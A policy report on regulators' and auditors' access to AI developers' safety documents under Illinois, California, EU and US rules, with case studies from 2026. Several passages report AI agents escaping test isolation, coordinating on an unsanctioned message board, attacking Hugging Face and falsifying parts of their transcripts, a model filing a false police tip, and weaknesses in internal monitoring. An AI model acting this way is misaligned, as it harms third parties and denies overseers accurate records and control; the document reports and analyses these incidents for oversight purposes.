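In Illinois, an auditor rather than an official gets access to the unredacted documents. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, which requires each large developer to commission an independent audit every year from January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the work, including the full versions of redacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking.

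The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The audit report must explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the information that the auditor reviewed. This description could be very useful to officials, who may learn from it which records exist. But the audit covers compliance, so an auditor could approve a developer that had followed an inadequate framework.

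The developer chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the law forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. Developers are also less free to hide a bad audit than employers are under New York City's hiring law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

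Illinois law also lets officials request the audit report "with redactions", but developers must already send them that version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Yet the law exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena or with the developer's consent.

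Developers must keep the full audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. DLA Piper takes this to mean any of the developer's frontier models, so a company that always has one on the market could never delete an audit report. Like California and New York, Illinois requires developers to keep passages cut from other published documents for five years, without specifying when the five years start.

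Under the enacted text of the Illinois law, developers do not have to write and publish a framework until January 2028, which is later than some summaries suggest. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and audits start a year later. The first auditors may therefore have very little history to examine.

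### The European Union's filing and access rules

The EU AI Act gives regulators access to documentation on request, and a voluntary code adds automatic filing. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, keep it up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. For models that pose such risks, the documentation must also cover adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

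Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for everything a developer has prepared under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Under Article 101, a developer that ignores the request, or knowingly or carelessly sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

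Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Officials who doubt a test result can therefore try to reproduce it. None of the American state laws gives officials an explicit right to test a model.

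The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds the filing rules. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act. Those that decline, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way. A signatory must give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and its full model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The signatory may file the model report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report immediately.

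Signatories can redact the filed documents only where national security law requires it, so they cannot withhold a passage from the AI Office as a trade secret. They must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The EU's regulator should therefore see more than its American counterparts, but the European public may see less than the American state laws require developers to publish.

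The Code also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to compile this material until the AI Office asks for it. They must keep documents on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. SB 53's five-year rule would be much clearer if it had a similar starting date.

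Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. The EU's general law on public access to documents also lets the Commission withhold documents if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. This protection is less certain than the exemptions in the American state laws, because the Commission may have to justify a refusal in court.

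### The federal voluntary framework

The US government has no comparable disclosure law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The order set no computing threshold for the models it covers, and Crowell & Moring note that it left this decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

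Officials with access to a model can run their own tests, which may reveal dangers that the developer missed. But they would need documents to learn what the developer found in its tests, how its safeguards work inside the company and why it decided to release the model. In early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore does not know which documents developers provide, whether developers may redact them or how long anyone must keep them.

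### The case for the lighter laws

Supporters of the lighter state laws can point out that a stronger bill than SB 53 might have failed and left California with no mandatory documents. SB 1047, which had a strong access clause, never took effect, while California developers have had duties under SB 53 since January 2026. The Assembly committee describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and lists the concessions to its opponents, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but several industry groups still opposed it.

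Security is another reason for caution. A full safety framework or model report may reveal weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. SB 53 contains a finding that disclosing incident reports and internal-use assessments to the public could threaten safety. These risks are a good argument against storing large numbers of unredacted documents in state offices, but a much weaker one against letting officials see documents on request. Officials could read a document at the developer's premises without taking a copy, as Illinois auditors may have to.

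Short summaries may also suit agencies with few AI specialists. California's OES mainly plans for and responds to disasters, and it would gain little from thousands of pages that nobody there had time to assess. European drug regulators received trial reports without results because nobody checked the files, and AI regulators could make the same mistake. But an understaffed agency could still use a right of access selectively, for example after an incident or a whistleblower's report.

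Developers also benefit from similar duties across the three states because they can write one framework and one model report for all of them. Morrison Foerster expects New York's changes to make compliance easier. This helps to explain why New York copied California's redaction clause, but it is a weak reason to omit a right of access. Developers already have to keep the redacted text, so letting the Attorney General read it would add little work.

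Companies might write less candidly if they knew officials could read every internal judgement, which is a serious concern, especially where the law does not specify what a company must write down. However, developers in California can already be subpoenaed, so a right to see the full framework would probably change their behaviour only slightly.

The best argument for the lighter laws is that officials can subpoena everything the old access clauses covered and much more, including test records. When they suspect a violation and know what to look for, they may not need a special clause. But a right of access would also let them read documents routinely. METR found the weak point in Anthropic's comparison of two models while reviewing a report it had no particular reason to distrust. A state official who had to open an investigation before reading the full text would be much less likely to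 try such a review.

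## What developers have disclosed and what regulators have had to ask for

Anyone can read a published safety framework, so outsiders have studied frameworks more closely than most other safety documentation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised, in connection with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish one. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

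### How the frameworks score

The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework gets 0% for a subject it never mentions and 100% for one it treats in an exemplary way. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

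Each overall score is the average of the scores in four areas. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which gave it an overall score of 34%, the highest of the twelve developers. OpenAI came second with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
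| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. At least one company has already published each of the commitments behind the 54%, so it is harder for a competitor to argue that this figure is too demanding. A company could more easily object to the benchmark itself, which the researchers call aspirational, because it applies standards from the nuclear industry to a much younger field.

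The low scores matter to overseers mainly because vague promises are hard to enforce. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it must first identify a commitment specific enough to be broken. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

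The ranking depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. AI Lab Watch also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, such as safety research and model reports. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced several times.

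Overseers would learn little about a company's unpublished records even from a perfect score. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework as written, so a company could ignore an elaborate framework and still score higher than a careful company with a short one. They give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model report. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities.

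Stelling and colleagues could establish these facts because xAI had published the draft. They could not have learned from a framework whether a company's test logs exist or whether its staff followed the framework's procedure.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI made a more definite promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. It said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

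In September the Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argued that the law requires OpenAI to follow the rules it chose for itself.

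OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The company called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI seems to regard assessments under the older framework as enough to comply.

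This defence is weakest for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger, so OpenAI had no existing result to translate into a tier. The omission is also awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

The system cards do not show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and left them out, or never assigned them. If it never assigned them, it probably broke its own framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, the question would be whether its published summaries were complete enough for SB 53. An official with the internal assessments could probably find out quickly which happened.

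The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so the Midas Project's complaint is an allegation. Neither the complaint nor OpenAI's confidence in its compliance establishes whether OpenAI broke the law.

The case also gives other developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers because OpenAI had specified what it would produce for every model. A company that had promised to "consider relevant risks as appropriate" could have published the same system cards without obviously violating its commitment.

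### Incidents reported late

Outsiders take longer to notice a missing incident report because they often don't know that anything happened. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 9 October Anthropic published a report on its models' unintended actions on real websites.

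The delay probably broke no deadline in California's law. A false tip that ends up as spam falls well short of the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Even for a serious incident, the 15-day period starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that searches its transcripts slowly gets more time. Philadelphia's police had the tip all along but could not have known that an AI model had written it.

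On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

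The date matters because the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites an account by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. The public does not know whether they also told the Commission late, though the Commission does.

### The first formal requests from the EU

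The European Commission's AI Office began collecting information informally in August 2025, through technical compliance dialogues. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the Commission, calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". The office gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026 and can use them where the dialogues are not enough.

The Commission first used its new powers three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the requests to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts give 29 August, but that is impossible because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the Commission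 had used the powers that week.

The Commission asked about two sets of subjects. Its safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and, by Virkkunen's account, covered:

- how they protect models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

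Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It picked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

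Many reports conflate the two subjects and imply that more than 30 companies had to explain their safety practices. The number that received safety questions is not public and may be much smaller. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties under the Act.

The document was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies are legally obliged to answer, but if one does not, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company if it still fails to respond. The August letters were therefore the mild first step of a formal procedure. The Act requires every request to set a deadline, but Euractiv's account of the interview with Virkkunen does not give one, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether a company replied late.

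Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Misleading answers can also lead to a fine, so a company's lawyers have a reason to check its answers.

For serious risks, the Commission can go further and restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Regnier publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen points out that a structured dialogue normally comes first. In that dialogue, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

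The AI Office has also opened channels for learning about documents and incidents that a developer has not mentioned. According to Mätzler, there is one for complaints, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on another company's model. Officials with a specific tip can ask much better questions than those who start from the published framework.

### When voluntary disclosure was not enough

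OpenAI and Anthropic were better placed than most recipients because both had already been talking to the Commission. The Commission was interested in Anthropic's three break-ins and the July incident at OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a news report on Euronext, officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

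Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the requests did not go to every developer, partly because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. In mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) summarises an October interview in which Virkkunen said that both had, along with several unnamed Chinese companies.

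The AI Office wrote to the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The judgement concerns documents about the summer's incidents, not all the safety documentation the companies had filed.

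The date of these requests is less certain than that of the August round. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, places them in October. If that is right, the two companies' voluntary cooperation kept their dealings with the Commission informal for roughly two months after it gained its powers.

Nobody has said publicly what was wrong with the volunteered documents, but the Commission's questions offer some clues. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a spokesperson's description of the questions from November, though it may refer to a further round of requests. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to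 monitor.

The number of incidents is a basic fact for an investigator. Either the Commission still did not have it after months of friendly contact, or it had a figure and wanted the companies to repeat it in an answer that they could be fined for getting wrong. Both would be good reasons to ask formally. Anthropic had already had to add a fourth incident to its count, so even an honest informal answer could have been out of date.

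This is only one episode, but it suggests that voluntary briefings are a poor substitute for the power to request information. The two companies briefed officials early, which was more than the law's critics might have expected. But the companies chose what to include, and the AI Office found that it needed more.

### Whether the law covers a test that goes wrong

The companies may be able to argue that they did not have to give the Commission any information about these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the models escaped while their developers were testing them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to these activities. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service.

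A Commission official, speaking anonymously, conceded that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a regulator should care about an escape, but not that the legislators gave this regulator the power to act. A court would have to decide whether the exemption depends on what the developer was doing, as Scannell argues, or can lapse because of what the model then did. Scannell's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "testing". The Commission's reading fits the purpose of a law about systemic risk. Without it, a developer could cause serious damage in Europe before releasing a model and not have to explain it to the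 AI Office.

The Commission may also have a less ambitious way to get the same documents. The technical documentation for a model on the EU market has to cover testing, so a request for it could cover a test that went badly wrong, even if the Act did not regulate the test when it took place. Stanciuc reports a related theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Neither approach would help much with a model the developer never releases.

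The companies have so far answered despite the dispute. They may have concluded that refusing would look worse, or they may have replied while disputing the Commission's authority. If the Commission tried to fine one of them, that company would have a strong financial reason to challenge the Act's reach in court.

### What is known about the replies

Both companies had replied by early December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc. People familiar with the matter expected formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission had announced no finding against either company.

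The replies are not public, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI and Anthropic sent transcripts and internal assessments or only written explanations, whether they withheld anything, or whether they answered on time. If the Commission opened a formal investigation, that would not show whether the replies were frank, because it might do so if they were evasive or if they were frank and revealed a violation.

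Even less is known about the other companies that received requests in August. There are no public figures on how many replied, how long they took or how many the Commission had to ask again. Such figures could eventually show how often AI developers answer a regulator with real powers, which the experiments with scientists cannot.

American regulators have also started to ask for documents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The demands show that an overseer can sometimes obtain safety documentation through a law that doesn't specifically address AI.

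### Secrecy among the overseers

Regulators also hold back information. The Commission sent its first requests in August but named no recipients until October, and it refused to say when OpenAI's incident report arrived. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since at least September. A European body therefore now has direct evidence about two of the most capable models, but the public may not see any of it.

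The United States has been even more secretive. The Information reported in November that the administration had refused to release information on its voluntary testing framework. Researchers can read the EU's Act and Code and compare a developer's obligations with what it has published, but they cannot do this for the US framework because the government will not disclose its terms. They also cannot tell whether a developer that says it cooperated gave officials everything they wanted.

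Officials have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. A detailed test result could show an attacker how to get past a model's safeguards, and a company may share more if it trusts the agency to protect its secrets. Naming a company before establishing any wrongdoing can also damage the company's reputation. But these reasons apply mainly to the contents of the documents. An agency could publish the number of requests it sent, the deadlines it set and the share of replies that were complete without revealing anything about a particular model.

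Such figures would let outsiders judge the overseer as well as the companies. Ramachandran and colleagues could measure how well the FDA's warnings worked, and how rarely the agency sent them, only because they had obtained the letters. Nobody can yet do the same for the AI Office, and the American framework does not even give outsiders a list of requests.

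## What reviewers with confidential access found that public reports left out

The European Commission has not explained what was missing from the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. METR, the evaluator that read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report, has said more about the private material it has seen. It has read both public and internal versions of Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

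Redacted passages had little influence on METR's view of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Redactions mattered more in autumn 2026, when METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The internal version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker and its research was speeding up more than readers of the public version would have thought.

### The same rating for a different reason

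One section of the August report covers the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic rated as low in July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

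Anthropic monitors the work its models do inside the company to catch harmful actions. In its public report, it admits that this monitoring has gaps but leaves out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The examples did not change the rating, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. The main remaining reason, limited ability, grows less reassuring as models become more capable. An official who knew only that the risk was "low" could easily trust that rating for too long.

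The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal report, not the records behind it, so they could learn only about problems that Anthropic had chosen to write down. In February and March, a METR employee had tested the monitoring directly for three weeks and found several weaknesses that no document could have revealed, because Anthropic had not yet found them. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

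### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The other section covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The public version said that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

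METR calculated from figures in the internal report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than 2, so the public wording was defensible, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks. But METR thought the August report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

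Anthropic had a right to redact METR's review, but it let METR publish the more candid sentence in November. The sentence contains no technical detail that a competitor could use. Anthropic could probably have published it in August too, when readers were trying to judge how close the company was to its threshold.

### How METR measured the acceleration

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

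Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

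METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. METR considered this split substantially uncertain too.

Confidential access helped METR judge whether the faster progress would last. Scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

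Some of the inside information was much less useful. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different estimate. As Brinsa notes, METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

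Anthropic has had this problem with the same subject before. When an earlier model, Mythos Preview, improved unusually fast, the company credited its researchers rather than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic describing its interviews with those researchers as its most direct evidence, but also as the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied heavily on non-public evidence to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

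### Would the evidence speed up competitors?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, because if the evidence shows which methods make AI research faster, competitors could copy them, leaving everyone less time to make the next models safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on the industry to slow down, and publishing those methods would work against that.

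In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, notes that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. That supports Anthropic's concern, but Cotra adds that companies also learn about safety practices this way, so each redaction can slow the spread of good ones. She thinks outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's November assessment fell well short of that standard, mostly for reasons outside METR's control.

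Anthropic openly acknowledges that the redactions also protect its commercial lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off" that it continues to assess.

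Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but said the company could still show the report to his committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that the two questions are separate. Members of Parliament do not train frontier models, so a confidential copy could speed up competitors only if it leaked. Leaks are a real danger, even from specialists. METR (2026) reported that in May attackers tried to reach its internal data through a part of its systems it had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But Anthropic already accepts some risk of a leak by sharing information with METR, and it could require members to read the document at its offices, as it may with auditors in Illinois.

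The acceleration argument therefore justifies keeping detailed research methods out of a public report. It is a weak reason to refuse an overseer confidential access, and it hardly applies to a general statement about how close a company is to its own threshold.

### What the logs showed at OpenAI

METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

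The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They could hardly have determined this from a list of the agents' actions, without the reasoning in the transcripts.

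The investigators needed several attempts to get adequate data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back once to answer questions about how it had assembled the data, and again to give them a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. A regulator who received the same files by post could have made that mistake and never discovered it.

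Even the full transcripts had limits as evidence. They were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The data also missed a small fraction of the activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had falsified parts of the record on a small scale.

OpenAI also decided which questions the investigators could examine. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded its internal investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their work does not show whether that report left anything out.

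OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public version. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

METR wants more access for future investigations. According to The Decoder, METR says thorough work would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

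### Access on the company's terms

METR worked under different rules each time:

| Subject | What METR could see | The company's control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Transcripts and messages from a period OpenAI chose | Could redact non-public information |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could redact the review or veto it, but did neither |
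| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal risk report, company data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence from the broader assessment |

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the six team members can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before this announcement, so their findings show what reviewers could learn with the older, narrower access.

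Even the new access is voluntary, whereas Illinois auditors will have access by law from 2028. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent of the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for these assessments. It accepts free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation, but it depends more on the companies inviting it back.

In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though the authors stand by their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt their honesty, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had a legal right to return.

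The companies that agree to such reviews are also unlikely to be typical, because a developer with more to hide has less reason to invite a reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the detailed comparisons of public and internal text all concern Anthropic. The gap between public and private evidence could therefore be wider at other companies than these few cases show.

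### A government tester with its own records

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can avoid some of these problems by testing models itself. In one test, it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

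The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August. Anthropic's analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October, alongside a second report from the institute. Because the institute had run the test, it did not have to ask Anthropic for a record of what happened. But such tests reveal little about how a developer monitors its models internally or how fast its research is moving. METR learned about both from Anthropic's private documents.

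The institute also needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. When a member of Parliament asked about Anthropic on 30 November, the government answered that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The government's answer did not name the models or mention the one Anthropic had withheld.

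## What a regulator can and cannot verify from documents

A government that tests models itself can form its own view of them, but most regulators will start from documents the developer has sent. They then have to establish whether a particular record exists, whether the set is complete, whether the text has changed since the date on it, and whether what it says is true. A company can satisfy a regulator on one of these points and still mislead it on the others.

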